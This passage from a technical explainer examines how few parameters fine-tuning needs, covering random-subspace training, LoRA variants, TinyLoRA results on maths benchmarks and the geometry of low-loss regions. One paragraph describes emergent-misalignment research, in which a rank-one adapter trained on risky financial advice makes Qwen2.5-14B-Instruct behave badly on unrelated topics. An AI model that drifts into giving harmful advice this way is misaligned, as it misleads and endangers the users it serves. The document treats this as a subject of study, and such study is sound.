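The same checkpoints also generalised better as the required dimension fell. They scored higher on unseen examples, and the difference between training and test accuracy shrank relative to the test error. Longer pretraining could both improve generalisation and lower d90, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. A theoretical argument also bounds the gap between training and test error by a term that grows with √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples, and doesn't depend on the total number of weights. Leaving out the constants, this term is about 0.24 for RoBERTa-Large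 on MRPC and 0.05 on QQP. However, the bound covers only models trained inside the subspace, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in one.

### Fewer numbers in larger models

To test the effect of model size, Aghajanyan and colleagues compared d90 across published models from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and XLNet. The cleanest test would have been to pretrain models of many sizes in exactly the same way, but they lacked the resources. On MRPC, models with more weights generally had a lower d90, and the trend also appeared on other datasets.

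These models differ in much more than size. BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base have nearly the same architecture, but RoBERTa was pretrained for longer and on much more text. On QQP, the SAID figure was 8,030 for BERT-Base and 896 for RoBERTa-Base. That ninefold difference is larger than the one between BERT-Base and BERT-Large, whose figure was 1,200. Going from RoBERTa-Base to RoBERTa-Large reduced the figure more than fourfold on MRPC but by only one grid step on QQP. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that the pretraining method matters a great deal among models of similar size, although they found no method that compensated for too few weights.

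Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train updates of as few as one number. They tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Larger models needed fewer numbers to reach 95% of their peak score, and the smallest updates improved only the larger models. They suggest that models with a trillion weights might need only a handful of numbers for many tasks.

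This bar has the same weakness as d90, which could explain part of the trend here. Morris and colleagues report two GSM8K scores for the untuned 7-billion-weight model, 76% in one experiment and 88.2% in a comparison that takes its baselines from other researchers. In that comparison full fine-tuning scores 91.7%, so the bar is 95% of that, or 87.1%, and the untuned model already exceeds it. The 3-billion-weight model starts at 76.0% and has to reach 82.7%.

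The trend still holds when the models are compared by gap recovery, which is fairer. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, full fine-tuning adds 15.3 points to the 3-billion-weight model and 14.9 to the 7-billion-weight one, so the gaps are almost equal. Training 16 numbers recovers 29% of the smaller model's gap, and training 252 recovers 80%. For the larger model, 13 numbers are enough to recover 66%, and 196 recover 87%. The larger model's advantage is greatest for the smallest updates and mostly disappears by a few hundred trained numbers.

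In the same results, training 196 numbers recovers only 29% of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, compared with 87% for the Instruct model, even though both have 7 billion weights and the Math model has had extra pretraining on mathematics. This may be because the Instruct model had already learned to follow instructions and present its answers properly, while the Math model still had to. If so, the number of parameters needed depends on everything that fine-tuning must change, including behaviour that has little to do with mathematics.

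*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports an even stronger dependence on size when data is scarce. Fine-tuning on just 29 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 greatly improved the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. A rank-one update also produced large gains in that model. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved little or got worse at the problems, even though their lower loss on held-out examples showed that they had got better at predicting the reasoning text. Imitating the style of the reasoning was evidently not enough to help the smaller models solve the problems.

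### Explaining the trends

If fine-tuning reweights existing mechanisms, a model that has learned more should need a smaller update because it has more to reuse. One experiment tests this by changing what a model knows while keeping its size fixed, so size alone can't explain the result. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operators, reduced the information it needed to learn a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. But they measured information, not the number of trained directions, and the same reduction would also occur if the earlier training had supplied parts from which the model then built a new mechanism.

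Better models may have less left to learn in the sense that they start closer to a good solution in weight space. Scores can't rule this out, because two models with the same score can be very different distances from a good solution. But having less to gain in score doesn't explain the trends in BERT and RoBERTa. Their classification heads start out random, so none of the models can do the task before fine-tuning, and the better models have to reach a higher score. Nor does it explain the results for the two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, whose score gaps are almost the same.

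The rival explanation is that the trends come from a wider low-loss region around larger or longer-trained models. Trained networks do have many flat directions, along which the loss barely changes. Moving along them preserves the pretrained model's existing performance, but fine-tuning requires directions that improve performance on a new task. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) calls the relation between a pretrained model's effective dimension and the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning unclear. Comparing models on a task for which pretraining is useless, such as learning arbitrary labels, could separate the low-loss-region explanation from reuse. If the larger model still needed fewer trainable parameters, the shape of the loss landscape would be the better explanation.

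Differences in training data could produce similar trends. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model averaged 74% on GSM8K, while a Llama 3.2 model of the same nominal size reached 60%. They mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If it did, a tiny update might be bringing out memorised solutions. That would be a kind of reuse, but poor evidence for a general mechanism for mathematical reasoning.

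These explanations can all be partly right, and pretraining probably changes several of the relevant quantities at once. The best-supported claim is that relevant earlier learning reduces the size of the update.

### The same problems with different written answers

The required number can vary greatly even when the model and the problems stay the same. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* fine-tuned two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on GSM8K problems, with the training answers written in 14 ways. Some gave only the final number, some explained the steps in words, and some were Python programs that an interpreter ran to get the answer.

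The researchers varied the size of a LoRA update, from rank one on two types of attention matrix up to full rank on all the matrices in attention and the other layers. They recorded the smallest update that reached a fixed accuracy on the training problems. That accuracy was 24.3% for the model with 1 billion weights and 63.0% for the one with 4 billion. These are LoRA sizes, not d90 values, so they are comparable only with each other. The table gives a selection, in millions of trained parameters:

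| Form of the training answers | 1B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 119 | 5,246 |
| Final answer with filler text | 83 | 2,730 |
| Brief equations | 31 | 533 |
| One or two sentences of explanation | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| The same with two irrelevant steps added | 7.3 | 533 |
| Unrestricted explanation by a larger Gemma model | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| Python program, run by an interpreter | 1.0 | 1.5 |

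For the 4-billion-weight model, the figure for bare answers is about 3,500 times the figure for programs. The bare-answer figure exceeds the number of weights in the model, which is possible because the two factors of a full-rank LoRA update together contain more numbers than the matrix they change. Filler text gives the model extra computation before it answers, but it helped far less than a real explanation.

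Much of the figure for bare answers probably reflects memorisation. The model had to reach 63% on the training problems, but after training on bare answers it solved only 15% of new ones, compared with 59% when the answers included one or two sentences of explanation. Across all 14 formats, those that needed smaller updates tended to give better results on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller.

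Errors in the training answers also increased the size of the required update, which grew from 3.9 million parameters to 2.7 billion when half of the short explanations led to a wrong answer. The errors made the target behaviour less consistent, but the pretrained model and its existing mechanisms were the same in both cases.

Reuse is a natural explanation, because a model that writes out its steps can apply a familiar operation at each one instead of doing the whole calculation before it writes anything. Consistent with this, formats that were already more predictable to the pretrained model tended to need smaller updates (a correlation of 0.82). But predictability doesn't fully explain the size of the update. Adding more irrelevant steps made the text more predictable on average, yet the required update was still hundreds of times larger than without them. Part of the Python format's advantage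 also comes from having the interpreter do the arithmetic instead of the model.

Written reasoning doesn't always reduce the number of parameters needed. On puzzles about rotating coloured cubes, continuing number sequences and counting rectangles, the 4-billion-weight model needed 0.4 million parameters with bare answers and 2.6 million with programs. On tasks such as converting numbers between bases, it needed 533 million with bare answers and 0.7 million with programs.

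The larger Gemma model needed fewer parameters than the smaller one in only five of the 14 formats, mostly those with full explanations, and more in the other nine. The paper suggests that larger models compress good reasoning more efficiently but need disproportionately more capacity to fit answers with little structure. That would count against the idea that a larger model's landscape lets it learn every task with fewer parameters. However, the larger model had to reach 63.0%, while the smaller one had to reach only 24.3%, and this difference alone could explain why the larger model needed more parameters in some formats.

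## Rank-one updates and updates of a few parameters

In random-subspace training, the experimenter fixes the directions beforehand, and training only sets how far to move along each. LoRA also trains the directions. A rank-one update is the smallest that LoRA allows, but it can still have millions of trained parameters. Later methods fix the directions again, which reduces the number of trained parameters to a few.

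### One direction in, one direction out

A rank-one update to a weight matrix is the product of a column vector b and a row vector aᵀ:

ΔW = b aᵀ

When the matrix receives an input x, the update adds this to its output:

ΔW x = b (a · x)

The dot product a · x is a single number that measures how strongly x points along a. The update adds b times that number to the output, so it can only add a multiple of b, and nothing else about x affects it. Suppose a = (1, −1) and b = (2, 0, 1). For the input (3, 1), a · x is 2, so the update adds (4, 0, 2). For the input (2, 2), a · x is 0, so the output doesn't change.

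This limits a single matrix severely but the whole model much less. In a feed-forward layer, which processes each position in the text separately, the output of the first matrix passes through a nonlinear function. A change to that output along one direction can switch many of the layer's units on or off, which can change the layer's final output in many directions. A rank-one update in one layer can also change the inputs to the updated matrices in later layers.

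Because training chooses a and b, a rank-one update can still have a high dimension. Rank-one updates to Llama 3 8B have about three million trainable parameters, roughly 9,000 times the 322 random directions that RoBERTa-Large needed for MRPC.

### The directions LoRA chose in GPT-3

Hu and colleagues tested rank one on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They trained 4.7 million numbers to adapt two attention matrices in each of its 96 layers. On turning questions into database queries, rank one scored 73.4%, rank 64 scored 73.5% and full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, with random variation of about half a point. On MNLI, rank one scored 91.3% and full fine-tuning scored 89.5%. The researchers don't expect such a low rank to be enough for every task. They think retraining all the weights could certainly do better on a task in a language the model hadn't seen in pretraining.

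Hu and colleagues also compared an update with the matrix it changed. For a rank-four update in layer 48, they measured how strongly the pretrained matrix already mapped the update's input directions to its output directions. The result was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own four strongest directions. The update had a strength of 6.91, about 21.5 times the pretrained matrix's 0.32 in the same directions. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies features that pretraining learned but did not emphasise.

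This is evidence for reuse that doesn't depend on counting parameters, but "amplifies" is too strong. The figure of 0.32 is the overall size of a four-by-four block of connections. It would be just as large if the pretrained matrix linked the first input direction to the third output direction while the update linked the first to the first, or if the connections in the two matrices had opposite signs. Amplifying a connection means strengthening the same link with the same sign, and the measurement doesn't test for that. The ratio also falls to about 1.9 for a rank-64 update. The comparison does show that the update lies in directions where the pretrained matrix is about 16 times as active as chance would predict.

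### From millions of numbers to one

One can write any weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W₀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, vᵢ, and writes one direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. All the vᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are all the uᵢ. This is the matrix's singular value decomposition. Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, used it to avoid training any directions. Their method, also called LoRA-XS, keeps the directions of the r strongest pieces and trains only an r × r matrix R that sits between them:

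W = W₀ + UΣRVᵀ

U and V contain the top r output and input directions, and Σ contains their strengths. The method trains r² numbers per matrix, however wide the model is.

The update is a sum of terms σᵢRᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ. With r = 1, R is a single number that reweights the top piece, changing its strength from σ₁ to σ₁(1 + R). With r = 2, R₁₁ and R₂₂ rescale the two strongest pieces, but R₁₂ connects the second piece's input direction to the first piece's output direction. This connection is new, because the pretrained matrix has exactly zero strength between those two directions. Four numbers are therefore enough both to strengthen old connections and to create new ones. Several mechanisms may also use the same strong direction of a matrix, so a direction is not the same thing as a mechanism.

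If LoRA-XS worked by reusing what pretraining had stored in these directions, replacing them with random ones should greatly reduce its performance. Bałazy and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa-Large at r = 4, or about 1,500 trained parameters. Random directions did equally well on SST-2, the sentiment task, and lost only 1.6 to 2.1 points on three other tasks, including MRPC. The pretrained directions help, but most of the performance doesn't depend on them. These counts aren't comparable with d90 because they leave out the classification head, which alone has more than 1,500 parameters. For MRPC, training also started from a model already trained on MNLI.

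LoRA-XS needs at least one number per matrix, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. Morris and colleagues removed this limit with a method they call TinyLoRA. It replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random r × r matrices P₁ to P_u:

W = W₀ + UΣ(z₁P₁ + … + z_uP_u)Vᵀ

Training adjusts only the u numbers in z, and several weight matrices can share the same z. If all of them share it and u = 1, the whole model has one trained number. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices to adapt, seven in each of 28 layers. Training 196 numbers therefore allows one per matrix, and if only 13 are trained, about 15 matrices share each number. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments because raising r from 1 to 2 helped slightly and larger values made the results worse.

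TinyLoRA is closer to a random subspace than to ordinary LoRA. Its update is linear in z, so each trained number moves the model along a line in weight space that the experimenter fixed without knowing the task. It differs from Li and colleagues' method only in using the pretrained weights to narrow the choice of random directions, so thirteen is a fair count of the dimensions it trains. The random matrices also mix the two effects of R, so each trained number usually both rescales existing pieces and adds connections between them.

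*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain a mathematical guarantee about performance on unseen problems. The guarantee is possible because an update of so few numbers compresses well enough.

### Thirteen numbers and grade-school problems

Morris and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version of the model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded an answer only if it exactly matched the correct one. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate written solutions. For each update size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best. These are the scores on GSM8K:

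| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single parameter by reinforcement learning added about 4 points. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do as well. Morris and colleagues attribute this difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method, since a written solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right.

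However, the comparison changes both the training method and the source of the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself, while in supervised training it imitates someone else's. The model's own way of solving a problem may be better than the one in the training data, or at least easier to strengthen. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers would separate the two effects.

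### A baseline from a different model

In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. They report that the 7-billion-weight model averaged 40.3% untuned, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers therefore gave 66% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%, as stated in the previous section.

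The four scores behind these percentages don't all start from the same model, so the percentages aren't a like-for-like comparison. The untuned and fully fine-tuned scores come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before any instruction tuning. The scores for 13 and 196 numbers are for the Instruct version. This is also why the untuned GSM8K score is 88.2% in this comparison but 76% in the first experiment.

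Other researchers have measured the untuned Instruct model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's own team, gives it 91.6% on GSM8K. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested many models under uniform conditions and covers the other five benchmarks. The third column of this table combines the two sources:

| Benchmark | Base, untuned | Instruct, untuned | Instruct, 13 numbers | Instruct, 196 numbers | Base, fully fine-tuned |
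|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 77.1 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 34.9 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 38.7 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 52.8 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

By these figures, training 13 parameters gained nothing on average and training 196 gained two points. The figures may understate the gains, because the tests used different prompts and settings. *A Sober Look* found that changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can move a score by up to 15 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Even so, 66% and 87% are clearly not true gap recoveries.

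The same mismatch makes two comparisons in the previous section less reliable, because it may have made the 7-billion-weight Instruct model look easier to tune with a few numbers than both the 3-billion-weight model and the Math model. The general trend with size has some independent support, because Morris and colleagues also found it on GSM8K when they compared each model with its own peak score.

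The GSM8K experiment has the advantage that every score comes from the same set-up, but its baseline of 76% looks low. It is 15 points below the figure in Alibaba's report and 12 points below even the base model's score. The baseline for the 3-billion-weight Instruct model also looks low in one experiment, which raised the model's GSM8K score by more than 10 points to 70%. That implies an untuned score below 60%, but the six-benchmark comparison lists the model at 76%.

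The most likely explanation is that the untuned models often lost marks for the format of their answers. *A Sober Look* reports that instruction-tuned models score lower when the prompt lacks the format they were trained on. A strict check of the final answer would also reject a correct solution in the wrong format. If so, a suitable prompt could have produced much of the gain from 76% to 91% without any tuning. The behavioural reading would count this as reweighting, but it would be little evidence about whether tuning 13 parameters can also build something new. The further rise to 95% with 120 parameters is harder to explain this way.

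### Knowledge, style and memory

This fits Morris and colleagues' theory that the model already has the knowledge and only has to learn a new style of answer. In their experiments, larger updates did tend to produce longer answers.

Work on full fine-tuning gives the theory some support. Zeng and colleagues counted how often models checked their work, backtracked, set subgoals or listed cases while solving problems. Qwen2.5-7B did these things often before reinforcement learning, and the rates changed little during training. Llama 3.1 8B did them rarely at first, and its rates of checking and listing cases rose three- to fourfold. This could help explain why Llama models need larger updates than Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained parameters and reached 85% with 500, whereas the newer Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% with 13.

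The theory may not extend to models with more to learn. In the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers with checking or backtracking from almost zero to about half. The trained model also solved many more problems than the base model, even when each had up to 128 attempts per problem. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training did more than make answers the model could already give more likely. These studies didn't test whether training only 13 parameters could produce such a change.

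Even if the model already had the knowledge, it may not have learned it in pretraining. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the Instruct models were post-trained on about 150,000 pairs of good and bad answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, which Morris and colleagues also used. The 13 parameters may therefore have adjusted something that earlier fine-tuning had built. This would still be reuse, but it wouldn't show that fine-tuning in general reuses what a model learned in pretraining.

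Some of the knowledge may also be memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models only the beginning of each test problem. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still answered about 21% of the MATH500 problems correctly, compared with 74% when given the full text. With the same truncation, it answered only about 1% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly. The difference between the two benchmarks suggests that the model had seen some MATH500 problems before, although a truncated problem can sometimes be guessed. Alibaba's team removed training texts that shared long sequences of words with test problems, but a filter like that can miss reworded copies.

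Morris and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics and say the results may not hold in fields such as science or creative writing.

### When tiny updates fail

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reported that rank-one LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared more than 12 methods on models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, full fine-tuning raised the average score from 40.5% to 44.9%, while rank-32 LoRA raised it to 42.5%. VeRA, which trains only scaling factors around frozen random matrices, raised it to 40.7%, a gain about 5% as large as that from full fine-tuning. The paper reports that rank-one adapters also severely limited the gains.

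Different learning rates may explain part of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for every method in their main comparison, whereas Morris and colleagues tuned the rate for each update size and tried values up to 20 times as high. The 4.4-point gap is also small and hard to measure reliably. *A Sober Look* found that most published attempts to improve this model by reinforcement learning made no meaningful difference.

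The starting model may matter just as much, because a model that already writes long, careful solutions can't gain much from a change of style. If tiny updates work mainly by changing style, they should help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but do little for such a model, and this is roughly what the two studies found.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't seem to work mainly in the directions that TinyLoRA uses. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that, when all weights are trainable, its changes tend to fall outside a matrix's strongest directions. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that trains the parts of the matrix along those strongest directions, often collapsed at high learning rates in that study and averaged 0.2% in Yin and colleagues' comparison. TinyLoRA is much gentler, since it leaves those parts in place and adds a small correction. But if ordinary reinforcement learning mostly changes other directions,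 TinyLoRA finds a different solution from full fine-tuning. Premise 2, that the restricted version does the same thing as the ordinary one, would then fail at least at the level of the weights.

### Looking at what a rank-one adapter reads

A rank-one adapter is easy to inspect because a · x is a single number at each position in a text. Researchers can record where that number is large and look for a pattern.

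Turner and colleagues and Soligo and colleagues used such adapters in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a similar set-up to test how robust the effect is, training a single rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on examples of risky financial advice. Although the adapter has only rank one, its update is scaled up heavily. LoRA multiplies the update by a constant divided by the rank, and this factor is 256 for the rank-one adapter, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapter in the same study.

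If a single rank-one adapter changes a model's answers on many subjects, the model must be reusing some of what it had already learned. The adapter can only add multiples of one vector, b, so it can hold little of the content of bad advice about, say, medicine, careers and money. The frozen weights must supply most of that content. But the base model may not have used b to represent bad advice. Adding b might instead push later layers into a state they never reached before. To distinguish these possibilities, one would have to check whether the base model's activations move along b when it reads or writes bad advice, and whether removing that direction changes how it handles such text.

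Adapters that could use several directions can also end up using only one. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied models that had learned facts their training examples implied but never stated. It compared the vectors that a LoRA adapter added at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage. On nearly every task, almost all these vectors lay along the same line. The adapter therefore acted much like one that adds a fixed vector, although the vector's size and sign could still vary.

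Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, looked most closely at what such adapters read. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1, with a rank-one adapter on each of seven matrices in every layer. This makes 448 adapters, with fewer than ten million trained numbers in total. They compared the result with full fine-tuning:

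| Benchmark | Untuned | Rank one | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The result isn't confined to mathematics, since GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions. The percentages are less precise than they look. On AIME, the scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, and two more from the rank-one model would have raised its gap recovery from 73% to 91%.

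Ward and colleagues then had a language model describe the passages where each adapter was most active. In examples they chose for being easy to interpret, one adapter responded to the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a reasoning model reconsiders. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers in the names of molecules. The language model classified 22% of the adapters as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary units in the adapted model's feed-forward layers. The adapters responded more often than those units to answers, instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that guide an argument.

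To separate mixed meanings, Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represented the 448 readings as combinations of about 2,000 features, with only a few active at a time. The language model classified 62% of these features as having one clear meaning, but they suspect that such automatic descriptions often miss what a feature does.

Disabling the attention adapters made the model worse, but it still beat the untuned model. When the feed-forward adapters were disabled, it did badly on all three benchmarks and fell below the untuned model on one. The largest individual effects came from layers in the middle and towards the end of the network.

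These results make it plausible that the adapters read information the base model already had. Any language model must register that the word "Wait" has appeared, and the base model probably represents exponents and chemical names too. The results don't show what the adapters do with that information. An adapter that responds to "Wait" could have identical readings whether it strengthens a reconsidering routine that the base model seldom used or connects the word to later computations that had never depended on it.

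Ward and colleagues tried to test the output side by adding the adapters' directions to the model's activations, but the results were inconclusive. Clear effects usually required more than 50 times the normal strength, at which point the model tended to write "Wait" over and over. Disabling an adapter shows that the fine-tuned model needs it, but not whether the base model already had the mechanism it feeds. Ward and colleagues leave identifying the circuits that the adapters connect to for future work. Without that, their adapter is good evidence that a rank-one change can produce most of the gain from fine-tuning on reasoning, but weak evidence about whether the gain comes from reuse.

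## Why small random subspaces contain good solutions

Training inside a random subspace can succeed only if the subspace contains a good solution. The directions are random rather than chosen for the task, so it is surprising that a few hundred of them can be enough. Much of the explanation is geometric and depends on the shape of the low-loss region and where the starting weights lie relative to it.

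### Hitting the low-loss region

In three dimensions, a random line or plane through the starting point almost surely misses a single target point. If the target is an infinite line, a random plane hits it but a random line doesn't. If the target is an infinite plane, a random line is enough. For a random slice to hit the target, their dimensions have to add up to at least three. The same rule applies to the ten-sum problem in 1,000 dimensions, where the solutions form a 990-dimensional set, so the slice needs ten dimensions.

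A real low-loss region is curved and may be limited in extent, so its dimension alone doesn't determine whether a random slice will hit it. In *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues instead measure how large the region looks from the starting weights. The direction of every point in the region can be marked on a sphere of radius one around the start. A slice through the start hits the region exactly when it contains a marked direction.

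Their measure of the marked set is its Gaussian width, w. To compute it, draw a random vector with normally distributed entries, take half the extent of the set along that vector, and average over many draws. The square of w behaves like a dimension: for a full unit sphere in n dimensions, it is about n. For a network with D weights, the threshold for a successful slice is then

d* = D − w²

The formula rests on Gordon's escape theorem, a result from 1988 about when random subspaces miss a set on a sphere. With k = D − d, and k larger than w², the theorem gives

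probability of a miss ≥ 1 − 3.5 exp(−(k/√(k+1) − w)²/18)

Well below the threshold, a slice therefore almost certainly misses the marked set. Above it, theory guarantees only that a slice will probably hit the set once its gaps and dents have been filled in. A neural network's low-loss region may have many gaps and dents, so the true threshold could be higher.

The threshold is low only if the region spans nearly every dimension when viewed from the starting point. The region looks larger from a closer starting point. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking at the night sky in a random direction, where the chance of seeing the moon increases as one gets closer to it.

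They tested the idea on small image classifiers with up to about 272,000 weights. As the number of random directions available to training grew, the chance of reaching a given accuracy jumped from near zero to near one. They then trained all the weights for 4, 8 or 16 steps before confining training to a random subspace. For high target accuracies, taking more of these initial steps reduced the number of directions needed. The initial steps used the task's own training data, so the experiment shows the effect of a better starting point but not of skills carried over from other tasks.

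### Stiff and flat directions

To turn this picture into a number, one needs the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Stiff directions have high curvature and flat ones almost none. Near a best setting of the weights, the loss above its minimum is approximately

½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + … + λ_D x_D²)

where xᵢ is the distance from the best setting along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. If training may end with a loss up to ε above the minimum, and starts at distance R from the best setting, the number of random directions it needs is roughly at most

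d ≈ Σ λᵢR² / (λᵢR² + 2ε)

Each direction's term lies between zero and one. It is close to one when λᵢR² is much larger than 2ε and close to zero when λᵢR² is much smaller, so the sum is an effective number of constrained directions. Larsen and colleagues derived this bound, and Cheng and colleagues recovered it as a special case of a more detailed formula.

Take a model with a million weights. Suppose 100 directions have curvature 10, the other 999,900 have curvature 0.000001, and 2ε is 0.1.

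| Distance from the start to the best setting | From the stiff directions | From the flat directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 999 | 1,099 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 109 |

Starting ten times closer cuts the required dimension about tenfold, and the calculation involves only distances and curvatures, not mechanisms.

Nearly all the saving comes from the flat directions, even though the loss hardly depends on them. Suppose the whole distance R lies along stiff directions. Correcting these uses about 100 of the slice's d directions, leaving d − 100 spare, and the resulting update also moves the weights a long way along the flat directions. The squared length of this drift is roughly R² × 1,000,000/(d − 100). With R = 10 and d = 1,100, it comes to 100,000. Multiplying by the flat curvature gives 0.1, which is the whole tolerance. At R = 1, keeping the drift within the same limit takes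 10 spare directions instead of 1,000.

A small random subspace is enough only if the loss is flat in most directions. Cheng and colleagues contrast this case with a low-loss region shaped like a small ball, with radius ρ and its centre at distance R from the starting weights. To reach the ball, a random subspace needs about D(1 − ρ²/R²) dimensions, where D is the number of weights in the model. For a model with a million weights, that is about 990,000 dimensions if the radius is a tenth of the distance, and about 750,000 if it is half. Starting close to a solution therefore helps little unless the low-loss region also extends far in most directions.

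Extra weights don't raise the threshold if they only add flat directions. Cheng and colleagues checked this with artificial loss functions that had 128 equally stiff directions and were flat in all others. As they increased the total number of dimensions from 1,024 to 16,384, the slice dimension at which half the random slices succeeded stayed at about 114. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% always took about 12 more slice dimensions.

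That is far sharper than the general theorem guarantees. For a million weights, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of a hit only when the subspace has about 5,900 more directions than the threshold, a margin more than 50 times the example's threshold of 109. Cheng and colleagues give a narrower range for regions that are wide in most directions, and the measured widths are consistent with it.

### The same distance in a different direction

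The bound of 1,099 assumes the least favourable case, in which the starting point is displaced along stiff directions. Suppose the curvature and the distance of 10 stay the same. If the displacement lay entirely along flat directions, the starting loss would already be within the tolerance and training would need no directions. If it were spread evenly over all million directions, Cheng and colleagues' detailed formula would give a threshold of one.

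Cheng and colleagues found the same sensitivity experimentally. Across artificial loss functions with five patterns of curvature, the simple bound was between 1.1 and 17.5 times the measured threshold. Changing only the orientation of the starting error moved the threshold by up to a factor of 37. The detailed formula, which accounts for orientation, had a median error of 0.45% over 30 combinations of orientation and curvature.

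They then measured the curvature of small trained networks and applied the same test to the quadratic approximation. In a convolutional image classifier, a short preliminary training run roughly halved the distance to the final solution, from 9.5 to 4.9, but raised the threshold from 431 to 744. In a small fully connected network, the distance fell by about two thirds but the threshold fell by only 7%. So the tenfold saving in the worked example is possible but far from typical, and a lower d90 after longer pretraining doesn't by itself show that the model started closer to its final solution.

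The quadratic approximation also predicts actual training poorly in these networks. The convolutional classifier needed 3,072 or 6,144 directions, depending on how they were generated, which is 7 to 14 times the predicted 431. The fully connected network needed 939, fewer than the predicted 1,478. The two tests use different criteria for success, which may account for some of the disagreement. The theory is better at explaining why a low threshold is possible than at predicting the threshold for a real model.

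The pretrained model that Cheng and colleagues tested, bert-tiny, needed 1,792 or 2,560 directions, again depending on how they generated them. That is about half a per cent of the number of weights they allowed to change, compared with 14% to 32% for the two small image classifiers, which started from random weights. We would expect this difference if pretraining makes the low-loss region easier to hit. But the tasks, architectures and success criteria also differ, and Cheng and colleagues say that this isn't a controlled comparison.

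### What else moves the threshold

Araya and colleagues use the term generalised co-dimension for their exact version of intrinsic dimension, which requires a random subspace to be certain to hit the solution set. An infinite flat surface in three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of one. The surface of a ball is also two-dimensional, but its intrinsic dimension is three because even a two-dimensional plane can miss it. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the extent of the whole solution set, and local measurements around one solution can't determine it.

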